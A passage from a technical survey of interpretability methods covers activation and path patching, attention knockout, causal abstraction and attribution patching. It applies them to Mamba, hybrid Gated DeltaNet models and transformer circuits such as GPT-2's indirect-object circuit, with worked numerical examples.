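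Because no softmax normalizes the coefficients, a researcher can remove one term by subtracting $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} x_j$ from the scan's output without changing the other terms.

### What circuit studies of Mamba could patch

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried this subtraction on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and it often failed to stop the model from using the earlier token. The convolution spans four tokens, so the inputs at the next three positions also carry information from that token. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, so it is difficult to work out how much to subtract for each position. Sen Sharma et al. instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average, which hides the token from all later positions at once. This also changes the tokens in between, so they could not make strong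 claims about what information reaches the final token directly.

They had no such trouble patching whole components. Patching the scan's outputs had strong effects only at the last token of the prompt, much as patching attention outputs does in GPT models.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut individual links between tokens by setting entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero across nine consecutive layers. Their prompts asked for facts, such as who owns a company. In both Mamba versions, cutting the links from the subject's tokens to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. The effect was similar in GPT-2. Cutting the links only in the third of features whose state decays most slowly had almost as large an effect, while cutting them only in the third that decays fastest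 did little.

The method leaves the convolution in place, so a token's information can still arrive through its neighbours. So a fall in probability is evidence that a link matters, but the token may still matter if the probability doesn't fall. Strangely, cutting the last token's link to itself over the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, and Endy and colleagues don't explain why.

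Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, patched the state itself. Their library, MambaLens, hooks the state at each token position, so it has to write out values that a fused scan would discard. They tested a 48-layer, 370-million-parameter model on sentences that name three people, repeat two of the names, and leave the third for the model to supply.

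Several experiments pointed to layer 39. Patching the parts of its convolution separately showed that the layer moves each name's information one position forward. Patching its state had an effect from one token after the name to the end of the prompt. The researchers could also change the answer more than 95 per cent of the time by subtracting one name's average representation from the scan's input and adding another's. They could not explain why the layer shifts names, or how earlier layers mark a name as a repeat.

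### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every standard attention layer, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026). Each head of a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix $S$ as its state. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives the update, which can be written as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} M_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad M_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top), \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

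The layer stores each value under a key. $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state it keeps, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly it replaces whatever it had stored under the same key. Unrolling the recurrence as before gives one weight for each pair of tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} \cdots M_i\, q_i$$

In Gated DeltaNet, tokens between an earlier token and the query can erase the earlier one. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1 and all keys have length 1. A second token with the same key as the first sets the first token's weight to zero for every later query, while one with a perpendicular key leaves that weight unchanged. In softmax attention, with the query and key fixed, a third token can change a weight only through the shared denominator. One stored number such as the LSE is therefore not enough to recover a Gated DeltaNet weight.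 A researcher can still get a full row of weights by starting from the query and working backwards through the text, applying one $M$ at a time.

These layers also begin with a convolution. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that the convolution feeds the queries, keys and values, so it affects both what the layer writes to its state and what it reads. A weight between two positions therefore doesn't isolate the interaction between two tokens here either.

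When the model reads a prompt, the kernel processes the text in chunks using matrix products and forms the state only at chunk boundaries, so most per-token states never exist, even on the chip. *Tandem* (2026) reports that the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B takes up 50.25 MiB per sequence, regardless of the prompt's length, so saving a copy after each of 1,000 tokens would take about 49 GiB. The final state can't replace those copies because it also contains information from later tokens.

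Researchers can get the state at a chosen token by ending the prompt there, since the model has to save its state to continue. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, used this method on prompts that list eight key-value pairs and ask for one value. They took two prompts with the same list but different questions, ran each up to its second-to-last token, copied recurrent states from one run to the other, and then continued the second run to the end. In Qwen3.5-9B, they focused on three consecutive Gated DeltaNet layers just before the attention layer that looks up the answer.

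| Copied from the other prompt | Share of answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The three layers' outputs at the last token | 0.99 |
| The three layers' states before the last token | 0.99 |
| The three layers' input at the last token, keeping the original states | 0.00 |
| The output of any one of the three layers at the last token | 0.00 |
| The states of either of two earlier groups of layers | 0.00 |

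Patching the output shows that these layers determine which item the model looks up, but not whether that information arrived with the last token or was already in the state. Patching the state shows that it was already there. The single-layer result is a reason for caution about studies that patch one layer at a time, although patching a single layer in one Granite model switched 93 per cent of the answers. Removing the three Qwen layers left accuracy at 100 per cent, because later attention layers still found the answer.

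Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, intervened earlier, between the context and the question. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, keeping only the KV cache from the context preserved 64 to 98 per cent of normal accuracy on exact retrieval, while keeping only the recurrent state reduced accuracy to zero. For instructions to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 per cent of normal performance, and the KV cache alone about 1 per cent.

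Discarding half of the memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could partly explain these collapses. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the value in the answer came from the first context and the language from the second.

The two studies copied the recurrent state at different points, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether it controls retrieval. Zeng and colleagues copied the state after the model had processed the question, when the state already contained the key to look up, whereas Afendulev and colleagues copied it before the question, so the model could still add the key afterwards.

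Both studies replaced whole states, so they do not show which earlier tokens contributed the important part of the state. *DeltaTrace* (2026) estimates this by tracing contributions to each output back through the state updates to the input tokens. Its scores are calculated attributions, so confirming one would still require intervening on the token or the state.

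## Which claims about a mechanism component outputs can support

Researchers often want to know which tokens an attention head's output came from. They usually can't tell from the output alone, because many different sets of attention weights give the same weighted sum.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose an attention head takes a weighted average of three tokens' values, which are the numbers 10, 20 and 30. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 20, even though the weight on the second token rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

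This example has three unknown weights and two equations: the weights sum to one, and the weighted sum of the values is 20. Any weights of the form $(t, 1-2t, t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5 satisfy both. In a real head, the output is a vector, so each of its $d$ dimensions gives one equation, and the sum of the weights gives one more. If the query token can attend to more than $d + 1$ tokens, infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the equations. With 128 dimensions and 32,000 visible tokens, there are 129 equations for 32,000 unknowns. The LSE doesn't add an equation, because adding a constant to every score changes the LSE but not the weights. In a model with learned sinks, the weights don't have to sum to one, so there is one fewer equation.

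*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) turned this count into a proof by also checking that the alternative weights are valid, since a softmax can't produce negative weights. The proof adds a vector to the true weights that changes neither their sum nor the output, such as (1, −2, 1) in the example, and shrinks it until no weight falls below zero. This is always possible because softmax weights are all positive.

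When one token gets nearly all the attention, the weights may be able to change very little without changing the output. If the first token in the example had a weight of exactly 1, the output would be 10, and no other weights could produce 10 because the other two values are both higher.

The proof assumes that the value vectors are known and that the weights can be any positive numbers that sum to one. Its length condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two tokens with identical values can divide their combined weight in any way without changing the output, however short the text. In small experiments with 64-dimensional heads, a researcher who has the values and the head output can solve for the weights of up to 65 visible tokens, provided that no value vector is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one. A prompt like "Paris is in" is well within this limit.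 Rounding errors can still make the solution unreliable when some value vectors are nearly such combinations of others.

### What the queries and keys add

The ambiguity affects only someone who works backwards from the output. In the example, scores of 0.69, 0 and 0.69 give weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), while scores of 0, 2.08 and 0 give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Both sets of weights produce the same output, but the scores determine which set was used. The theorem of Brunner and colleagues therefore does not limit the recomputation described earlier, which starts from the queries and keys.

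Even without the actual queries and keys, knowing that the weights came from them rules out many alternatives. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof omits this constraint. A head's full table of scores is a product of queries and keys, so its rank (the number of independent rows) can't exceed the length of a key vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier with 64-dimensional keys on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternative weight tables for each. Every alternative preserved the head's outputs but needed scores of rank higher than 64, so the head could not have produced it. They still conclude that weights can be non-unique. They sampled the alternatives at random, so a more careful search might find one that the head could produce.

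A researcher can also measure an attention weight by changing a value. Raising the second token's value from 20 to 21 raises the output by 0.2 if the weights are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and by 0.8 if they are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The rise equals the token's weight because changing the output of the value projection doesn't affect the head's queries or keys, so the weights stay the same. This requires an intervention and a new run, but not reading a query or a key.

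### What each kind of claim requires

Claims about attention heads differ in how much access they need. The example sentences below are invented and describe one imaginary head.

| Claim | Example | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the model an effect arises | "Head 7 in layer 12 supplies the information that makes the model answer 'Paris'." | Replacing that head's output and measuring the answer |
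| Which token a head reads from | "At the last token, head 7 puts 80 per cent of its attention on 'France'." | Reading the query and all the visible keys, or changing the value for "France" and reading the head output |
| Why it chose that token | "Head 7 attends to 'France' because layer 5 marked it as a country." | Changing what layer 5 contributes to the query or key, and recomputing the weights |
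| Whether an intervention changed the choice or the content | "Patching layer 5 changed the answer because head 7 read a different token." | Reading queries, keys and values in both runs, and replacing the queries and keys separately from the values |

Component outputs are enough to support a claim about where an effect arises, as long as the patch replaces only the output of head 7 and not that of the whole attention block.

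Attention weights alone can't support a claim about why a head attended to a token. Recomputing the attention score gives the immediate reason, a large dot product between the query and key, but doesn't explain what put the matching information into those vectors. To explain that, a researcher has to change something earlier in the model and check whether the attention weight changes, or break the score down into contributions from learned features of the query and key.

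A change in an attention head's output can come from its attention weights or from the values they multiply, so the output alone can't support a claim about which one changed. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 10 and 30 and weights 0.8 and 0.2, so its output is 14. After a patch in an earlier layer, the output is 26. The weights may have changed to 0.2 and 0.8 while the values stayed the same, or the first value may have risen from 10 to 25 while the weights and the second value stayed the same. The head's output rises by 12 in both cases.

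With the queries, keys and values from both runs, the researcher can compute the output for the new weights with the old values, and for the old weights with the new values. These two effects don't always sum to the combined effect. Each of the changes above adds 12 to the output alone, but together they add only 15, for an output of 29, so there is no unique way to divide the effect between choice and content. This is a particular risk with patches to the residual stream, because they can alter queries, keys and values at once.

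In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) separated the query and value routes in a known GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name. Patching queries changed the results, but patching values had no measurable effect.

### Matching a hypothesis to something the researcher can set

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, explains why these claims need different kinds of access. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) applies the theory to neural networks by treating the algorithm and the network as two causal models, each with variables and rules for computing them. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm a non-empty set of network variables and a rule for translating their values. The sets can't overlap, and the alignment ignores any network variables left over.

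One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".

To test whether a network has a variable for the first pair, a researcher runs the network on another input whose first pair doesn't match, and copies the activations aligned with that variable into the original run. In the algorithm, neither pair would now match, so the answer should change to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The copying is activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating "interchange intervention" and "activation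 patching" as synonyms. This test differs from patching alone because the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the result of each patch in advance.

To test a hypothesised mechanism by intervention, a researcher must set the network variables that correspond to the variables in the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that an attention head first selects a token and then copies its content. The selection corresponds most naturally to a row of attention weights, which the researcher cannot set directly inside a fused kernel. The researcher must either test the selection indirectly, through the queries and keys, or switch to an attention implementation that exposes the weights.

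An attention head's output is a poor substitute for its attention weights. Suppose the hypothesised variable is whether the second token gets more than half of the attention. If the three tokens have values of 10, 20 and 30, the answer is yes for weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and no for weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), but the output is 20 in both cases. Geiger and colleagues note that an alignment fails if the same internal representation would need two different readings.

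A component-level explanation can still be correct. In causal abstraction, marginalisation removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. Removing the attention weights this way leaves a model in which queries, keys and values directly determine the head output. An algorithm with one variable for what the head adds to the last token can accurately abstract that model, but it does not specify how the head selected the information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

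### When the matching is too flexible

Real activations are long vectors of real numbers, so two of them are rarely exactly equal. A researcher might therefore be able to train a function to recover the selection from component outputs, but a flexible enough function can recover almost anything from them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for alignments that use an arbitrary reversible function of each layer's activations. Such a function translates the activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, and the inverse function translates the result back. Under five assumptions, some function of this kind aligns any network with any algorithm that solves the same task:

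- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's state identifies the input, the function can compute what the algorithm would have computed for that input. If each possible answer has a state that leads to it, the function can make the swap produce a state that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The test then measures what the function computed, and the network may never have computed the variable.

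Experiments with the Pythia language models showed that training can find such functions. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the hypothesised variable was the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible, nonlinear alignment, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible alignment scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of a linear alignment followed the model's performance much more closely.

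These alignments failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new material is a useful check. However, Sutter and colleagues also found that some alignments generalised to unseen inputs of the same kind.

An obvious but incomplete remedy is to allow only linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, which would mean the restriction excludes little. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, citing several studies of nonlinear representations. A later paper shows that linear functions can also mislead.

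Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a failure that needs only two directions in a model's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. For example, $g$ could be −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, while $n$ makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. The model never uses $g$ to choose the verb. The same state can also be described with the coordinates $g$ and $q = n - 2g$. A masculine singular subject has $g = -1$ and $n = -1$, so $q = 1$. Copying $g = +1$ from a sentence with a feminine subject, while holding $q$ at 1, makes $n$ equal to 3 and the verb plural. The patch makes gender appear to control the verb, but the connection comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

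Sutter and colleagues found a false gender effect in Pythia-1B using a function only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same method found a direction that seemed to hold the carried digit in two-digit addition. Patching it changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two-dimensional subspace the method found lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly seemed to need it. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

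For attention, this is a reason to prefer the model's real weights to a learned approximation. A weight has a fixed place in the model's computation, so it doesn't have to be trained to match the head's selection. A direction in the head's output that seems to encode the selection could succeed in patching experiments for the same reason as the false gender effect.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

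Even so, the missing attention weights may not matter much. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, lists interpretability among the advantages of attention because the weights indicate which positions are relevant to a model, but critics argue that the weights are a poor guide to relevance even when researchers can see them.

A token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing to the head's output, which supports the critics. A token's vector also picks up information from other tokens as it moves through the layers. Brunner and colleagues found that this mixing is strong in BERT, although the original token usually remained the largest single contributor to its own vector. Heavy attention to the position of "France" in a late layer therefore may not be attention to the word itself.

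They also showed that part of a visible attention pattern has no effect on the output. Their "effective attention" removes the part of the weights that cancels out when the head adds up the values. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts got longer. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaked at a separator marker between passages, but effective attention did not.

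In the example with values 10, 20 and 30, weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both have an effective attention of about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't sum to one, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative that remains a probability distribution. Effective attention depends only on the head output and the values, so a researcher can compute it without the queries or keys and without recomputing the softmax. But it is the same for a head that gives most of its weight to the second token and one that gives that token little weight, so it can't support a claim about which of these happened. Telling them apart requires the attention weights, which the fused kernel hides.

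The best-known experimental case against treating attention weights as explanations is *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace. They trained models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most models read the text with a recurrent network and then used a single attention layer to combine the results. Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and the effect of deleting the word, and often found only a weak correlation. They then held the rest of the model fixed and searched, one example at a time, for weights that were as different as possible from the real ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found such weights.

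The equation count makes the success of that search less surprising. A yes-or-no prediction depends on a single number, so the alternative weights had to preserve far less than a head's whole output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that the alternative weights didn't come from any model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each example, whereas a trained model has to produce its weights from the text using one set of parameters. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one, and proposed four tests:

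- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets this barely reduced accuracy, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway.
- They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those from the search over single examples.
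- They gave the weights from each model to a simpler classifier that processed every word separately. Weights from the original models helped it, while those from the imitating models were much less useful.

The last test suggests that the original weights carried more information than the alternatives about which words matter for the task.

The exchange shows that a large attention weight doesn't prove that a word caused a prediction, and that finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't make the real ones meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that whether attention counts as an explanation depends partly on how explanation is defined. Both papers studied mainly recurrent networks with one attention layer, so their measurements don't transfer directly to a transformer with hundreds of heads.

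Neither paper disputes using attention weights for narrower claims, such as that a head took 80 per cent of its mixture from one position, which is what the weight measures. The claim that this made the model answer "Paris" also requires the value at that position and an intervention on the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the same caution to heads that attend strongly to the correct name and tend to copy the names they attend to. They write that those two measurements do not show that a head copied the answer in the original run.

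## Experiments that intervene inside attention

Many patching studies replace only the output of a whole block or the residual stream between blocks. This can show where an effect occurs, but explaining how it occurs often requires access to queries, keys, values or attention weights.

### Patching at block boundaries

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, the Qwen3 study mentioned earlier, examined models that can write out their reasoning before answering. With this thinking mode on, the models got better at "planning" constraints, such as writing at least 300 words, and worse at "precision" constraints, such as using no commas. The patching experiment used 215 cases in which a model met a constraint in one mode and failed it in the other. Hooks saved one block's output at every prompt token in the passing mode and wrote it into the failing mode. The model then generated a new answer.

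Averaged over layers, these patches turned 32 to 58 per cent of precision failures into passes, depending on model size, but only 14 to 40 per cent of planning failures. The paper interprets this to mean that the prompt's activations more often contain what the model needs to meet precision constraints, while planning depends more on the reasoning the model writes later.

With access only to block outputs, an experiment like this can support the claim that changing one layer's attention output changes whether the model meets a constraint. It can't show which head was responsible, which tokens that head attended to, or whether the change came from the attention weights or the values. The paper's appendix also describes patches to individual heads, but these replace slices of the block output after the output projection. That projection has already mixed every head into every coordinate, so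 the patches do not isolate a head.

A more basic problem with the design is that the patches should have transferred almost nothing. The two prompts, printed in the appendix, are identical except for an empty thinking block at the end of the thinking-off prompt, and the patches covered only the shared part. In a causal model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so both runs should have the same activations over the shared part, apart from rounding. The restored answers may instead come from tiny numerical differences that grew as the model wrote a long answer, in which case precision failures may just be easier to undo by chance. This would explain why patching attention blocks and patching MLP blocks gave success rates within 1.2 percentage points of each other in every model. Writing a run's own activations back into it would test this explanation.

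Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or function name either agrees with the code or contradicts it (for example, "odd" where the code tests for even numbers). They then patched the residual stream of four models, one layer and one token at a time. The patches that changed the predicted output were at the altered word or code in early layers, at a few later tokens in middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in late layers.

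This is good evidence about where the information is at each depth. Since only attention moves information between tokens, some attention heads must have moved it. Residual-stream patches can't identify those heads or show what determined which tokens they attended to. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest path patching as a next step.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts are the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

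Ordinary activation patching lets a change spread through the rest of the model by every available route. Path patching restricts it to one route, from a chosen sending head to a chosen input of a receiving head. To test whether head A affects the query of head B, the researcher runs the model four times:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
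3. Run the original prompt again with A's output replaced by its corrupted version and all other heads' outputs held at their original values. Record the query that B would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only B's query with the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Because step 3 holds the other heads fixed, A's change can reach B's query through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through a third head.

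Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 with large positive effects, which they called name movers. At the last token, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". When applied to a name, their matrices ranked that name among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

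They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), therefore help the model answer "Mary" by changing where the name movers attend.

Replacing an S-inhibition head's whole output would not have shown this, because the logit difference could fall either from the head's direct effect on the prediction or from its redirection of another head. Patching only the other head's query isolates the redirection, and comparing that head's attention weights before and after the patch shows how its attention changed. A hook can replace a query even when the model uses a fused kernel, but the researcher would have to recompute the attention weights to see this change.

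Wang and colleagues did not test the name movers' keys and values in the same way. They argued that the name movers' values mostly copy the input token, and that the key for "Mary", which comes early in the sentence, probably contains little information about the task. The S-inhibition heads also cannot change the keys or values of earlier names, because they act at the last token and a causal model does not pass information back to earlier tokens.

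For the S-inhibition heads themselves, they patched queries, keys and values separately. Values mattered most, keys had a smaller effect, and queries had no significant effect. Tracing the circuit further back, they found an important route through each of the three inputs:

| Receiving heads | Input patched | Heads that supply it | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query at the last token | S-inhibition heads | Turns attention away from "John" |
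| S-inhibition heads | Value at the second "John" | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Carries the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | Key at the token after the first "John" | Previous-token heads | Marks that token as one that follows "John" |

Once Wang and colleagues knew the route, they could work out what the S-inhibition heads send by patching only head outputs. They built prompts that changed which name repeats (the token signal), where that name first appears (the position signal), or both, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. Inverting the token signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John", and inverting both reduced it to −3.16. The name movers therefore rely mainly on where the repeated name is, rather than on which name it is.

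### A circuit that works through keys and values

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) ran similar tests on Qwen3-1.7B in *A Circuit for Plural Reference* and found a different route. Their prompts look like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which the model tends to continue with "them". In the corrupted version, "bike" replaces "sister", which makes "them" less suitable. Two heads in layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice of pronoun.

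Patching these heads' queries at the last token did not affect the prediction. Patching their keys or values at the position of "sister" made "them" much less likely. Changing "sister" to "bike" therefore affected the prediction through the heads' keys and values at that word, not through their queries. Patching the heads' outputs would have lowered the probability of "them" either way, so it could not have distinguished these two routes.

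The results differ from those in GPT-2 partly because the prompts differ. Replacing all the names in Wang and colleagues' sentences removes the repetition that the S-inhibition heads detect, so it changes the name movers' queries. Replacing "sister" changes the word the head reads, and the queries at the last token may hardly change. A null result for the query means that this particular difference between prompts does not pass through the query, though the head still needs its query to find the word.

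Dang and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that affect the values at "sister", and singled out head 9 in layer 17. They interpret it as the head that groups Mary and her sister into one plural entity, because the last token attends to the whole phrase in that head. But the last token comes after "sister", so that attention cannot affect the value at "sister". The attention pattern may be informative about the head, but it doesn't explain the route they patched.

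### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks connections between tokens instead of paths between heads. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed it to study how models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). To block attention from one token to another, the researchers set the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero after the softmax. They did this in every head, over a window of 9 consecutive layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 in the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each model.

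Blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt ("is owned by") lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last token first collects information about the relation and then about the subject. Removing the whole attention output at the last token could show which layers matter, but it would remove both kinds of information together.

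Knocking out a token before the softmax removes its contribution to a head's output and also increases the head's attention to the other tokens. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to tokens with values 10, 20 and 30, so its output is 15. Subtracting the first token's term leaves 9. Knocking out the first token instead raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes 22.5. If performance drops after a knockout, either change could be the cause.

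Recent studies use controls to separate these explanations. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cuts the link from a cultural identity to an associated item only in heads that earlier tests had picked out. As controls, it cuts the link from an unrelated identity in the same heads, and the original link in randomly chosen heads from the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cuts links in every head over windows of four layers and, as a control, cuts other kinds of links in the same layers.

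Knockouts can also reveal an effect that does not appear in attention outputs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies phrases that make a model change language. Zeroing the stored keys and values of the trigger tokens identified layers 0 and 17 as the critical ones. No single layer's attention output at the last token accounted for the trigger's effect. Zeroing differs slightly from a standard knockout because a key of zero gives a score of zero rather than minus infinity. The erased token can therefore still take a share of the attention, although its zero value adds nothing to the output.

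As in the Mamba knockouts, information can also reach a token through other tokens when the direct link is cut. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Cutting a colon's attention to an earlier token that named a shape left 99.7 per cent of answers unchanged. Cutting attention to the shape token from the tokens in between left 90.6 per cent unchanged. The tokens in between also read the answer directly from the image, and the colon could get it from them.

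Geva and colleagues also zeroed whole attention and MLP outputs at the subject's last token and concluded that early MLP blocks supply most of the facts the model gathers there. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention blocks contribute more than MLP blocks at that position in Qwen-based models.

### Attribution patching and the saturated softmax

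Activation patching needs a separate run for every value it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from gradients. If $a$ is an activation in the original run, $a'$ is its value in the corrupted run, and $R$ is the chosen result, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

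$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial R}{\partial a}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. The formula assumes the result keeps changing at the rate measured at the starting point. That assumption often fails for queries and keys because they feed into a softmax.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 10 and 0. The first token's score is 6 and the second's is 0, so the first token gets a weight of 0.9975 and the head output is 9.98. A patch to the first token's key lowers that token's score to −2. Its weight falls to 0.119 and the head output falls to 1.19, a change of −8.78.

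At a score of 6, however, the softmax is saturated, meaning the weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the score barely affect it. The gradient of the output with respect to the score is only 0.0247. Multiplying this by the change in score, −8, gives an estimated effect of −0.20, about 45 times too small. Attribution patching would therefore rank this key as unimportant, even though patching it switches the head to the other token.

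The estimate can also be too large. If the first score starts at 0 and a patch raises it to 6, the gradient is 2.5 and the estimated change is +15. The true change is +4.98, since the output can never exceed 10. Kramár and colleagues worry less about overestimates because researchers can check the highest-ranked components with real patches, while a component that the estimate misses may never get checked.

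Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax. For a query, it combines the corrupted run's query with the original run's keys to get the new attention weights. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{query}} = \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ and $a'_{ij}$ are the attention weights before and after the patch. The correction for keys is similar, except that changing one key affects the weights of every later query. In the example, the two weights change by −0.878 and +0.878, and the gradients with respect to them are the values, 10 and 0. The estimate is −8.78, which is exact because the head output is linear in the weights. In a full model, the gradient still approximates the effect of everything computed after the weights.

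Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In a test of factual recall with the largest model, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches caused large changes in attention. Recomputing the softmax recovered many of them, and doing so for all queries and keys took less compute than two extra forward passes. The correction requires the attention weights and their gradients. A fused kernel returns neither, but as shown earlier, a researcher can calculate both from values that hooks can read.

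AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the result by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which breaks the cancellation when that layer carries the indirect effect. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

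### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the nonlinearity next to the patched component. They measured how sharply the final result curves as an activation changes and compared this with the curvature of the activation function alone. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent.

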